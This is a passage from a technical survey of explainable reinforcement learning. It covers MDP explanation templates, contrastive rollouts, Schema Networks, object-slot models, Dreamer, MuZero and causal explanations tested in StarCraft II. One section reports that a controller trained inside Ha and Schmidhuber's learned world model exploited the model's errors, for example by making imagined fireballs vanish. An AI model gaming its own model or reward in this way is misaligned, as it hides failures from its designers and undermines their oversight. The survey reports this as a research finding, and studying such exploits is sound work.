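Khan and colleagues tested the method on two problems. In the first, a planner advises computer science students at the University of Waterloo on which two electives to take in each of three academic terms. The transition model came from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. The problem has 117.4 million states but only four reward terms, and the program took about a second to produce an explanation once the policy was ready. The explanation needed only one term in 134 of the 182 test states and two in the other 48.

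The second planner decides when to prompt people with dementia as they wash their hands, and its explanations are for caregivers who want to check that a prompt makes sense. None of the 382 test states needed more than six of the 19 available terms. On both problems, explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. In course advising, the second-best action was worth on average 46% as much as the best when one term was enough, and 81% as much when two were needed.

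Discounting made some of the handwashing sentences hard to read. One recommends doing nothing, partly because this is likely to lead to a state without a prompt "about 12.71 times". This is a discounted count, so it is higher than it seems. With the discount factor of 0.95, even a state that the person occupied at all 100 steps of the planning horizon would score only 19.9. Khan and colleagues accept that users may need the discounting explained. They had also simplified the original system by assuming that the planner can see the whole state, so the explanations apply to the simplified planner's decisions.

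The user study covered only course advice. It involved 37 computer science students, who each saw three explanations from the program and two from human advisers. For the program's explanations, this gave 111 responses:

- In 59%, the student could understand the explanation without further information.
- In 76%, the student believed it was accurate.
- In 71%, the student found that it gave extra information that helped with the decision.
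- In 69%, the student wanted more information, often about things that the model left out, such as interests and career plans.

Students at first disagreed with 26 of the recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those cases. The explanations could therefore persuade students, but this doesn't show that the students were right to change their minds. About two-thirds found the advisers' explanations easier to understand than the program's. Having both kinds was most convincing to 57% of the students, while 32% chose the advisers' alone and 11% the program's alone. The sample explanation that Poupart and colleagues show from the study gives a "79% chance" instead of the template's "0.79 times", so the results may not apply to the raw templates.

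The advisers were interested in the transition model itself and thought its probabilities would help them check their impressions of which courses were hard. Students instead kept asking for a comparison between the recommended courses and the ones they preferred. Khan and colleagues extended the program to show the same terms for both choices.

### Asking a robot when and why not

Khan's method needs a model already written for planning, and many robots have none. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, wanted to help people who work alongside robots. They point out that even a co-worker who can inspect a robot's control code may not gain useful insight into its behaviour. Their system builds a model of the behaviour from the states the robot passes through and the actions it takes, so it can work with hand-written rules,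 a table of action values or a neural network.

People supply a list of predicates, which are statements that are true or false in a given state. Suppose the delivery robot's predicates are "it is raining" and "the load is heavy", and someone asks when it takes the long route. The system collects the recorded states in which the robot took it and finds three combinations: rain with a heavy load, rain with a light load, and dry weather with a heavy load. To avoid listing all three, it looks for the shortest logical formula that covers these states and no others, which is "it is raining or the load is heavy".

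To answer "why didn't you take the ramp?", the system compares the current state with the states in which the robot takes it. If it is raining and the load is light, the only difference is the rain. The robot can reply that it stayed off the ramp because of the rain, and that it takes the ramp when the weather is dry and the load is light.

Hayes and Shah also present these answers as a way for non-experts to find faults. A person who knows that the ramp is safe in light rain could see from the answer that the robot is too cautious. But the answer gives only the conditions under which the robot acts, not what the robot expects to happen on a wet ramp. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues objected in 2018 that the method shows what an agent does but does not explain why in terms of rewards or transitions. They also expected the answers to become unwieldy in larger problems. Ten predicates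 allow 1,024 combinations, and the shortest formula that fits the robot's behaviour may be long.

### Comparing two futures

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues proposed answering "why this and not that?" by simulating both courses of action. The foil is the alternative the person has in mind. In their example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A person might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up.

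The program first turns the foil into a complete policy. It adds a bonus to the agent's learned action values:

Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)

Q_t holds the learned values, and Q_I is a bonus for the actions named in the question. If the delivery robot values the long route at 8 and the ramp at 4, a bonus of 4.5 raises the ramp to 8.5, and the simulated robot takes the ramp. The program learns the bonuses by simulation from extra rewards, which are weighted by e^−(d/σ)², where d is the distance from the state in question. The weight falls to 0.37 at a distance of σ and about 0.0001 at 3σ, so the simulated agent follows the person's suggestion at first and then returns to its usual behaviour.

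Van der Waa and colleagues chose this design over forcing the agent to follow the suggestion. It lets the agent depart from the suggestion when doing so brings more reward later, including from more chances to carry out the suggested actions. Their printed formula for the extra reward appears to have a sign error. It subtracts the learned action's immediate reward from the foil's, which would penalize the foil whenever its immediate reward is lower.

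The program then runs each policy in the transition model to produce a rollout, a sequence of future states. If the agent has no explicit model, a separate learning program can estimate one. The program translates the states into terms that people supplied, such as "next to the forest", and the results of actions into outcomes, such as "in a trap". Designers mark each outcome as good or bad. Finally, the program removes everything that the two futures share and reports what would happen only under the agent's own policy. A fuller version also reports what would happen only under the foil.

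When outcomes are random, the program can produce a single path by following the most probable transition at each step. For the delivery robot, that path would leave out the risk of a fall, which is why the robot chose the long route. The most probable result of taking the ramp is a safe crossing and a reward of 10, which looks better than the 8 for the long route. Van der Waa and colleagues mention building a Markov chain instead, which would keep the less likely outcomes and their probabilities. The explanation would then need to include those probabilities, since a plain list of possible outcomes doesn't distinguish a 1% chance of a fall from a 50% chance.

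Van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 82 people using example explanations from the grid world. The examples differed in whether they covered a single action or the whole policy, and in whether they gave only the contrast with the second-best choice or listed all the consequences. Participants saw the examples in pairs, chose the one that better helped them understand the agent and then said which properties had influenced them. They tended to favour explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. The researchers caution that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so an explanation of a single action may have seemed trivial.

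The preference for more information is in tension with the purpose of contrasts, which is to leave information out. A later user study, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), found that people often preferred complete explanations of a policy to contrastive ones, and that the complete explanations were never worse, at least when they were a reasonable size. Contrasts may still be useful for policies too large to explain in full, but neither study shows this.

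### Assumptions behind the early methods

Khan's method could handle 117.4 million states because the course-advising problem was highly structured. In the worst case, the time needed to compute expected visits grows with the cube of the number of states, but decision diagrams avoided most of this work. Van der Waa and colleagues left larger problems to future work and noted that simulating several policies could take a lot of computation.

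Like the earlier trees and rules, all of these methods relied on people for their vocabulary. Khan and colleagues assumed that variables had meaningful names, and renamed the variables in the handwashing problem to make them more user-friendly. Van der Waa and colleagues suggested training classifiers to recognise each concept, but someone still has to choose the concepts. A classifier can also make mistakes, in which case the explanation will be wrong about a future that the transition model predicted correctly.

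Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot justify the transition probabilities or rewards themselves. Their proof that an action is best holds only within the model. If the delivery robot's rewards were stored as two variables, the program would use the model's incorrect 0.01 risk of a fall to prove that the ramp is the better route, and would report that the robot stays upright 0.99 times. A few of the Waterloo students asked how many records the probabilities were based on, which the explanations didn't state.

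The evidence from human studies was also limited. The Waterloo study and the grid-world survey recorded people's opinions and preferences but did not test whether they could predict an agent's next action or notice an error in its model.

Khan and colleagues left it to future work to explain agents that have to learn their model. Van der Waa's separately trained model can be used for such agents, but the agent makes its decisions without that model, so the model's rollouts may not be faithful to them. Some later researchers instead trained agents to predict future states and to choose actions using those same predictions.

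## Neural models with objects, graphs and learned codes, 2014 to 2020

A robot's camera produces a grid of coloured pixels, without labelled variables or objects such as "rain" or "block". Earlier models based on trees and rules needed a person or a separate program to turn the pixels into named terms first. From 2014, several groups kept objects or places as the units of their models and left the rest to a simulator or a neural network, so people could still read part of the result. Latent world models, which make predictions in a code that the network learns, later dominated the field.

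### A physics engine with a few unknown numbers

The laws of mechanics are already a readable transition model for things that move and collide. In *A Physics-Based Model Prior for Object-Oriented MDPs*, Scholz, Levihn and colleagues (2014) gave an agent these laws in the form of a physics engine, a program that computes how solid bodies move. They considered relational models not compact enough for real-world robotics. With an engine, the agent only has to learn what differs from one object to another. According to *Plug and Play, Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021), the agent holds beliefs about each object's inertial parameters, such as its mass, and about physical constraints on its motion, such as a wheel that only rolls forwards.

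Suppose a robot pushes a cart with a force of 20 newtons, and the cart gains 0.5 metres per second every second. If nothing resists the push, the cart's mass is 20 / 0.5 = 40 kg. The agent can use this mass to predict how the cart will respond to any other push, which helps explain the much faster learning that Scholz and colleagues found. A person can also check the mass by weighing the cart.

But the estimated mass can be wrong even when it fits everything the robot has seen. If friction absorbs 10 of the 20 newtons, the cart's real mass is 20 kg, yet a model without friction still predicts the effect of a 20-newton push perfectly. For a 40-newton push, it predicts that the cart will gain 1 metre per second every second, when the cart would actually gain 1.5. The model's estimate of 40 kg combines the effects of mass and friction, but a reader would take it for the cart's mass alone.

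In his doctoral thesis, Scholz made the engine stochastic so that it could represent uncertain outcomes. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Jonathan Scholz* (2015) lists the tests, which progressed from moving objects on a table to handling a utility cart and getting past arbitrary obstacles. The robot decided when to update its estimates and used them to choose between motor controllers.

### Schema Networks

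*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) learns the rules of video games from data, including rules that a physics engine doesn't supply, such as a brick vanishing when a ball touches it. A vision system gives the model a list of entities, each with yes-or-no attributes. A schema is a small rule stating that a particular attribute or reward will be present at the next step if certain attributes are present now and, in some cases, the agent takes a certain action. Like the rules of Pasula and colleagues, a schema is a template that applies to any suitable entity.

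Several schemas can predict the same thing, and the model treats them as alternative causes:

P(attribute is present next) = 1 − Π (1 − P(schema k is active))

The product runs over all the schemas that predict the attribute. A single active schema makes the probability 1. For positions, an extra rule keeps an entity where it is unless some schema moves it.

To learn schemas, the program looks at each entity and its near neighbours at one moment and at the result a moment later. Suppose it has these four records from Breakout, a game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks:

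| Ball beside brick | Brick is red | Paddle on the left | Reward follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |

The program picks a rewarded record, say the top one, and looks for conditions that hold in it, never hold together in an unrewarded record, and cover as many other rewarded records as possible. "Brick is red" fails because it also holds in both unrewarded records. "Ball beside brick and brick is red" holds in no unrewarded record but misses the reward in the second row. "Ball beside brick" covers both rewarded records, so it becomes a schema. The program then deletes any unnecessary conditions, sets aside the rewarded records the schema covers, and repeats the process on the rest, up to a fixed number of schemas. An exact search would take too long, so Kansky and colleagues find each schema approximately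 by linear programming.

This procedure fails if the same conditions lead to different results. Kansky and colleagues note that such contradictions might appear in environments with random outcomes, and they removed the contradictions from their data beforehand. Like DOORMAX, the method could not learn the delivery robot's risk of falling.

### Planning backwards from a reward

Most planners start from the present state and work forwards. A Schema Network can also start from a reward and ask what would cause it. Its planner works in five steps:

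1. It runs the model forwards over a fixed number of steps to see which rewards might be possible.
2. It picks the earliest possible positive reward and assumes that the agent gets it.
3. It works backwards through the schemas to find the causes of that reward, the causes of those causes and so on, until it reaches actions the agent can take now. If it finds no consistent chain, it tries another reward.
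4. Keeping that reward fixed, it looks for a chain that also avoids as many penalties as it can.
5. The agent carries out the actions, and the planner repeats the process.

The forward pass filters out only some impossible rewards. For example, if an entity could move to A or to B, and a reward requires it to be in both places at once, the pass can still mark the reward as possible. The backward search then fails, which rules the reward out.

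For a reader, the backward chain is already close to an explanation. The paddle moves left to meet the ball, so that the ball bounces towards a brick and earns a reward by hitting it. The planner finds its actions by following these links, so the explanation would be faithful. Kansky and colleagues say that people can interpret the learned structure and that it makes prediction errors easier to trace to particular parts of the model, but they did not test this with readers.

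The experiments tested whether the Schema Network carried over to new versions of Breakout and compared it with A3C, a model-free method that trains a neural network to choose actions. A3C trained on 200,000 frames of the standard game, and the Schema Network trained on 100,000 frames of a smaller version. Neither trained further on the new versions.

| Average score per game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Network |
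|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | not reported | not reported | 36.33 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

Raising the paddle by a few pixels ruined A3C's policy. The Schema Network's model was still correct because the change did not affect how balls bounce. The scoring favoured A3C because its figures average the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Network's average all five.

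Another test measured whether the agents had learned what causes a reward. Six colours of brick gave a point and two colours took one away. In training, the bad bricks appeared at random places, but in the test they filled one half of the wall. The Schema Network scored 5.77 on average, A3C with entities 1.55 and A3C without them −3.80. Scores varied a lot from game to game, with a standard deviation of 4.30 for the Schema Network and higher for A3C, so this result is less clear-cut than the others.

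All of this was done in one family of games, with deterministic rules and an error-free list of entities. Every pixel of every object counted as a separate entity with 53 possible labels, so the model did not have to discover objects. Abdolshah and colleagues doubt that the model's treatment of position would suit physical scenes in which objects have many attributes.

### Objects connected by neural networks

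The interaction networks of Battaglia and colleagues, published a year earlier, replace rules with two neural networks. One computes the effect of one object on another and runs once for each connected pair. The other predicts what an object will do next from its current state and the sum of the effects on it. Because every pair shares the same network, the model can handle more objects than were present in training. In 2018, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues applied this idea to simulated robots and used the model for planning. Their graph has body parts as nodes and joints as connections.

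A reader can look up the effect that the model computes for any pair, but that effect is a list of numbers without units or names. Kansky and colleagues add that interaction networks can't plan backwards from a goal through a chain of causes. Abdolshah and colleagues note that adding a new kind of object requires retraining the whole model. They instead learned a separate model for each class of object, so a new object of a known class can be added without retraining the transition model.

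These models still needed someone to say what the objects were. Veerapaneni, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2019), in *Entity Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without this. Their system, OP3, has a fixed number of slots for a given scene, each holding a learned code that should come to describe one object. OP3 predicts each slot's next code from three things:

next code of slot k = function of (code of k, effect of the action on k, Σ effect of slot i on slot k)

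The sum runs over all the other slots. With nine objects there are 72 ordered pairs, and the same network handles all of them.

OP3 has to divide the scene among its slots. Each slot produces a small picture and a mask marking the pixels it accounts for, and OP3 combines these into a full image. It starts with random guesses for the slots' codes, compares the combined image with the real one, and adjusts the codes to reduce the difference. Without the randomness, the slots would be identical and would all keep describing the same thing. OP3 also predicts the next frame and corrects the codes again when that frame arrives, so it can also use movement to distinguish objects.

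Veerapaneni and colleagues trained OP3 only to predict where a dropped block would come to rest among others, then tested whether it could build block towers from pictures. Training scenes had up to five objects and test scenes up to nine. OP3 built 82% of the towers correctly, compared with 24% for SAVP, a video prediction model that doesn't process objects separately. O2P2, an object-based model from *Reasoning About Physical Interactions with Object-Oriented Prediction and Planning*, is a more informative comparison. It reached 76%, although it was given labels showing which pixels belonged to which object.

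In a harder version, the blocks were already on the table and the agent might have to move one out of the way. Here the slots helped the planner as well as the predictions:

| Blocks to place | OP3, choosing where to grip by coordinates | OP3, choosing which slot to grip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 91% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| 3 | 41% | 55% |

SAVP, which also chose coordinates, achieved 54% with one block and 28% with three. Most random coordinates miss every block, so a planner that can choose "the object in slot 2" wastes fewer tries.

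The masks let a person see which block a slot stands for and where OP3 predicts it will land, but not why, because the code might hold the block's weight, its shape or a blend of both. A slot also doesn't always stand for a single object. In videos of a real robot arm moving cloths, OP3 at first put a towel, the arm and the dark edges of a container in one slot because of their colour, and separated them only after the arm had moved. The evaluation on these videos was purely visual, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

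### A route through remembered places

Another way to keep part of a plan readable is to build it from things the agent has already seen. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) did this for navigation. It treats each observation in the replay buffer, the agent's memory of past observations, as a point on a map, and the plan is a route from point to point.

To estimate distances for the map, the agent first learns a policy for reaching any given goal, with a reward of −1 for every step. The value of a goal is the total reward the agent expects on the way there, so a goal seven steps away has a value of −7, and reversing the sign gives the estimated distance. The program connects two observations if the estimated distance between them is below a limit, then finds the shortest route with Dijkstra's algorithm. The agent heads for the next waypoint on the route,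 or straight for the goal if it is close enough. In two simple mazes, the policy failed to reach distant goals on its own, but with the map it reached goals more than 100 steps away almost as reliably as near ones.

A single bad estimate can make the search choose a bad route. If the true way from the kitchen to the garage takes three stretches of five steps, but the network estimates the direct distance at 4, the search will choose the direct connection because 4 is less than 15. Eysenbach and colleagues call such errors wormholes, and address them by training several networks and combining their estimates. If three networks give 4, 16 and 17, the largest estimate is 17 and the average is about 12, so with a limit of 10 on direct connections, either would remove the false one. In tasks with images, the method needed several networks to work at all, but how their estimates were combined made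 little difference.

A person could also catch this mistake, because the route is a series of pictures, and a garage four steps after a kitchen looks wrong to anyone who knows the house. This is an advantage over a list of action values. The agent uses this map to decide where to go, whereas the abstract policy graph of Topin and Veloso only explains a finished policy.

The map gives the number of steps between two pictures but doesn't show what the agent will do or meet on the way, and a neural network picks each movement. Someone can see that the robot is going through the hallway to reach the bedroom, but not why it swerves halfway along. If the search finds no route, the agent falls back on the policy alone, and there is no route to inspect.

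### Learned codes and the controller that cheated

In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber took a more radical approach, in which the network learns all of its own terms for describing the environment. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) recount in *World Models* that the pair showed an agent could train entirely inside a simulation generated by its own model.

Ha and Schmidhuber's design has three parts. A vision network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the code. A memory network takes the code and the action and predicts a probability distribution for the next code. A small controller chooses actions from the code and the contents of the memory network. In one experiment, where the agent had to dodge fireballs in a game based on Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller only on the memory network's predictions and then moved it to the real game.

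At first the controller learned to exploit errors in the model. It moved in ways that kept the imagined monsters from firing, and it could make some fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks didn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random so that no trick worked reliably, but too much randomness made the imagined game too hard to learn from.

This is the same problem as planners exploiting a model's errors, except that nobody could inspect this model line by line. People could still spot the exploit because the vision network can turn codes back into pictures, and a fireball that goes out in mid-air is easy to see. An equally serious error in something less visible, such as the chance that a monster fires, would be much harder to notice.

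### The parts of Dreamer

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed this approach further in the agents PlaNet, Dreamer, DreamerV2 and DreamerV3. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) lists the six parts of DreamerV3's model. In the table, x is the image, h is a code for the history and z is a code for the current image.

| Part | What it computes |
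|---|---|
| Sequence model | the new h, from the previous h, z and action |
| Encoder | z, from h and the image x |
| Dynamics predictor | a guess at z, from h alone |
| Decoder | a reconstruction of x, from h and z |
| Reward predictor | the reward, from h and z |
| Continue predictor | whether the task goes on, from h and z |

While the agent is acting, the encoder computes z from each new image. An imagined rollout has no images, so the dynamics predictor estimates z instead, the reward predictor estimates the reward, and the sequence model moves on to the next step. The policy and value network both train on these rollouts, so the agent needs less experience of the real environment.

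The transition model consists of P(z|h) and the rule that updates h. In PlaNet and the first Dreamer, z includes continuous numbers, and in the two later versions of Dreamer, it is a set of discrete symbols. Nobody assigns meanings to these symbols, so listing them doesn't make them readable.

The decoder can turn an imagined future into a series of images that people can view. But the policy receives h and z, not the images, so a detail in the code can change the action even if the decoder fails to draw it. DreamerV3 also uses its imagined rollouts only in training. When it acts, its policy picks an action from the present h and z, so a decoded future shows what the model predicts but plays no part in the choice. To use the model for explanations, Singh and colleagues had to add a reverse world model, which predicts earlier states from later ones.

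### MuZero's code need not describe the board

Dreamer's learned code must contain enough information to reconstruct the image. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, does not require this of its code. It plans by tree search, as AlphaZero does, but is not given the rules of the game. It still reached superhuman play in several games.

MuZero has three networks. The first turns the observations into a code. The second takes a code and an action and returns the next code and a reward. The third takes a code and returns a value and a set of promising actions. In training, the program starts from a recorded position and runs the model on the actions the agent took from there. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the actual reward, the predicted value with how the game later went, and the suggested actions with those the tree search ranked highest, but it never compares the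 code with the position on the board.

A person can look at MuZero's search tree and see which moves it considered and how highly it valued them. In AlphaZero's tree, they could also set up any position and check it against the rules, but MuZero's tree stores a list of numbers in place of each position. Beyond the first move of a search, MuZero can consider illegal moves, though it learns in training to give them little weight. Researchers have since used probes to look for the board in such lists, but MuZero's training does not require the numbers to encode it.

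### Accurate predictions and good decisions

Dreamer and MuZero were designed around different views of what a transition model should be good at. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, point out that a vision researcher may judge a model by how realistic its images look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on the task. Lambert and colleagues studied a version of this problem in 2020, calling it objective mismatch. Training usually rewards a model for predicting the next state accurately, but the agent needs a model that leads to good decisions.

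Suppose the delivery robot has records of 1,000 trips by the long route and 20 over the ramp, with two falls. A traffic light on the long route was red on 700 trips, but it has no effect on the reward. Two models fit these records differently:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a red light | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Risk of a fall on the ramp | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Log-likelihood of all the records | −620 | −700 |
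| Value it gives the ramp | 9.4 | 4 |
| Route the robot takes | ramp | long route |
| True average reward | 4 | 8 |

Log-likelihood is a standard measure of fit, and higher is better. Model A scores much higher because so many of the records are of the traffic light, yet planning with it sends the robot over the ramp. Lambert and colleagues found that more accurate next-step predictions did not always come with higher reward. They could also alter a model so that its accuracy stayed high while the planner using it did much worse. As one remedy, they tried giving more weight in training to the states that matter for a good plan.

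Objective mismatch also affects readers, because someone who hears that Model A fits the records best has learned almost nothing about whether to trust its choice of route.

Grimm and colleagues (2020) turned the agent's needs into a definition. Take a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a value to each state. A model is value equivalent to the environment if, for every policy π and every function v in those sets, both give the same result for

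r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s'|s,π(s)) v(s')

in every state s, where r is the expected reward for the step. This is the Bellman calculation, so the agent would compute the same values with the model as with the real probabilities. The model may be wrong about everything else. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, and if they include every possible policy and function, only the true environment does. Grimm and colleagues argued that this principle helps to explain the success of MuZero and similar agents. A small network can't represent everything, so it should represent what affects the values.

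### A correct decision with a false explanation

The same freedom can make an explanation false. For example, the delivery robot might have a third route, through a walled yard. It gets through with probability 0.8 and earns 10, but with probability 0.2 the gate locks it in. A technician has to fetch the robot if it is locked in the yard or has fallen on the ramp, so both states have a value of −50. This example ignores discounting.

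Suppose a learned model uses one code, 17, for both states and predicts it with probability 0.1 after the ramp and 0.2 after the yard. The ramp is still worth 4 and the long route 8, and the yard is worth 8 − 10 = −2. All three values are exactly right, and so is the decision to take the long route.

Suppose an engineer trains a decoder to translate codes into words, to find out why the robot avoids the ramp. The decoder can give only one translation of code 17. If the robot has tried the ramp and the yard equally often, two-thirds of the cases of code 17 came from the yard, so the best single translation is "locked in the yard". The resulting explanation is that the robot avoids the ramp because of a one-in-ten chance of being locked in the yard. This is wrong, since the ramp has no gate. An engineer who believed it might repair the yard's gate, which would leave the ramp as dangerous as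 before.

A faithful explanation would be that the ramp has a one-in-ten chance of leading to something worth −50. That is all the model contains, and it is of little use to anyone who wants to make the ramp safer. Better translation can't solve the problem, because the model no longer distinguishes the two states.

Merging the two states is harmless to decisions only while both have the same value. Suppose the robot gets an arm that lets it right itself after a fall, with a penalty of 5. The ramp is now worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 and is the best route. But code 17 can have only one value. If that value is the average over the robot's past cases, −35, the robot values the ramp at 5.5 and keeps taking the long route. In the terms of Grimm and colleagues, the agent now needs a value function that gives the two states different values, and the model is not equivalent for that function.

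MuZero's training does nothing to prevent such a merger. Dreamer's training makes it less likely if the two states look different, because the decoder must reconstruct the image of each. However, Veerapaneni and colleagues note that models trained to reproduce pixels have trouble capturing small but relevant features. Such models are more likely to miss the bolt on a gate, which may be only a few pixels wide, than a fallen robot that fills much of the image.

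### Objects in 2025 and 2026

Latent models have remained the standard. Chu and colleagues report that agents that learn or plan with them can match or beat model-free methods in Atari games, continuous control and Minecraft. Singh and colleagues chose DreamerV3 for their explanations because they considered it one of the more successful frameworks of its kind. Zidan and colleagues list PlaNet, the Dreamer family, MuZero and three large video or simulation models (Sora, Cosmos and Genie) as the field's milestones. None of these models divides the world into explicit objects as OP3 does.

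Object-based models remain a smaller line of research. Zidan and colleagues give them their own category, but say that the groups working on latent models, video prediction and objects often develop their methods in relative isolation. SOLD, which Mosbach and colleagues presented in 2025, combines object and latent models by learning slots from pixels and training its policy on imagined rollouts, as Dreamer does. They reported better results than DreamerV3 on simulated robot tasks that depend on relations between several objects. Such tasks suit a model made of objects, so the result doesn't show that slots would help as much in a game like Minecraft.

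Even where slots work well, they have no labels. A person has to look at the masks to find out that slot 4, say, represents the red block, and to check that it still does after the arm has passed in front of the block.

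## Causal models of how actions affect the environment, 2019 to 2026

A transition model can predict the next state accurately without showing what brought it about. Suppose the delivery robot has made 1,000 trips over its ramp, and its records include the weather and whether passers-by had their umbrellas up:

| Weather | Umbrellas | Trips | Falls | Share of trips with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
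| Rain | up | 180 | 54 | 30% |
| Rain | down | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Dry | down | 800 | 40 | 5% |

A model based only on umbrellas forecasts the robot's falls well, predicting a 30% risk when umbrellas are up and 5.6% (46 falls in 820 trips) when they are down. But if the building's manager read the model and banned umbrellas, the model would predict a 5.6% risk for every trip, while the robot would still fall on 10% of trips. Rain makes people open umbrellas and also makes the ramp slippery, so banning umbrellas would not change how often the robot falls.

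A causal model states which variables influence which others and what changes when someone sets one of them from outside. Researchers call this an intervention and write it with the word "do":

P(fall | umbrellas down) = 0.056, but P(fall | do(umbrellas down)) = 0.1

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable it explains. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term u, which stands for everything else:

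umbrellas = g(rain, u₁)

fall = f(action, rain, u₂)

A causal model predicts the result of an intervention by replacing the variable's own equation with the chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged. For example, banning umbrellas leaves the risk of a fall at 10%, because umbrellas don't appear in the equation for falls.

An ordinary transition model predicts the effect of one kind of intervention, the agent's choice of action. It doesn't show which parts of the state matter, or what would happen if someone changed one of them. A factored model lists parents for each variable, but a parent only has to help predict the variable. If the model has no variable for rain, for example, umbrellas could be listed as a parent of wet ground without causing it.

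### An influence graph drawn by hand

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) used causal models to explain agents that have no transition model of their own. In its main example, an agent plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building a base and an army. The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train a unit or attack. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the causal model's nine variables: the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks, the number, health and location of the agent's units, the enemy's location, and the numbers of units and buildings destroyed.

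The researchers drew the graph by hand and labelled each arrow with an action. In this "action influence model", a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. For instance, the number of units depends on the depots and barracks only when the agent trains a unit. A program stores the agent's steps as it learns to play and fits the equations to them by regression. Each step updates only the equations for the action the agent took.

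To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action until it reaches rewards. The depot allows more units, and more units destroy more of the enemy. If a chain is long, the program reports only its first and last links.

To answer a "why not?" question, the program compares two causal chains. In one example, an agent with one supply depot, two barracks and 22 units builds a depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks instead. The program works out the state in which barracks would have been the better choice. That state has three depots, and the number of depots is the only difference between the chains. The program therefore answers that the agent built a depot to have more depots, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings. This answer omits the steps linking depots to that goal, but people in the study also saw the relevant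 part of the graph.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the fitted equations could predict the agent's next action. They predicted that the agent would take the action tied to the largest difference between a variable's current and predicted values. These predictions were correct 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II with linear equations, but at most 57% of the time for a walking robot with continuous actions.

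### The StarCraft II study

Madumal and colleagues then recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and divided them evenly into four groups. One group watched the game without explanations. Another received explanations built from a template by Khan and colleagues, which name a variable that the action is likely to increase. The other two received causal explanations, one in the standard form and the other using a more detailed graph that included low-level actions.

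Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They watched five 15-second clips, asked as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked, and rated the answers. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing. Four of the new clips showed behaviour that followed a chain from the training clips, and the other four required participants to combine chains.

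| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | p-value against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 0.930 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 0.097 |
| Causal, standard | 10.90 | 0.006 |

The standard causal explanations also beat the relevant-variable ones (p = 0.034). Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned very little. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the standard causal group still averaged 10.90, or about 5.4 correct predictions out of 8, compared with 4.2 for the group without explanations. The extra detail in the fourth condition did not help.

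On five-point scales, people rated the standard causal explanations 0.7 to 1 point higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, sufficiency of detail and satisfaction. The difference in ratings of whether the explanation helped them understand was smaller and not significant (p = 0.316). The explanations also did not significantly change people's trust in the agent on any of four measures. The researchers suggest that trust needs longer interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

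This is stronger evidence than the Waterloo students' opinions, because people had to use what they had learned. But the graph came from researchers who knew the game, and participants rated their own experience with StarCraft II at about 2 out of 5, so some of the gain may have come from learning how the game works rather than how this agent decides.

### Explanations that name a later action

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same four researchers, identifies a related weakness. The fitted equations describe the environment, so they show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it.

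To find out what was missing, they asked 30 people to explain the behaviour of StarCraft II agents in their own words and sorted the 240 answers by content. People often mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible, such as training soldiers after building barracks. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

The new system has three parts. A small decision tree, trained to imitate the agent, supplies the facts that separate one choice from another. The hand-drawn causal graph removes any facts that have no causal link to the action. A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, predicts the agent's later action. When asked why the agent trains a marine instead of building barracks, the old system answers that the agent wants more units. The new system adds that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units and that having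 more will enable it to attack.

The decision tree imitated the agents better than the old equations did on all six test problems. The gain was large for a car that must climb a hill (88.7% versus 69.7%) but under one percentage point for a simulated moon lander.

A second study had 90 participants. Each saw three scenarios and three types of explanation, in varying combinations, and made four predictions per scenario. In the fight and rescue scenarios, participants predicted the agent's next action. In the collaborative scenario, they chose their own next action to help the agent build something.

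| Share of correct answers | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
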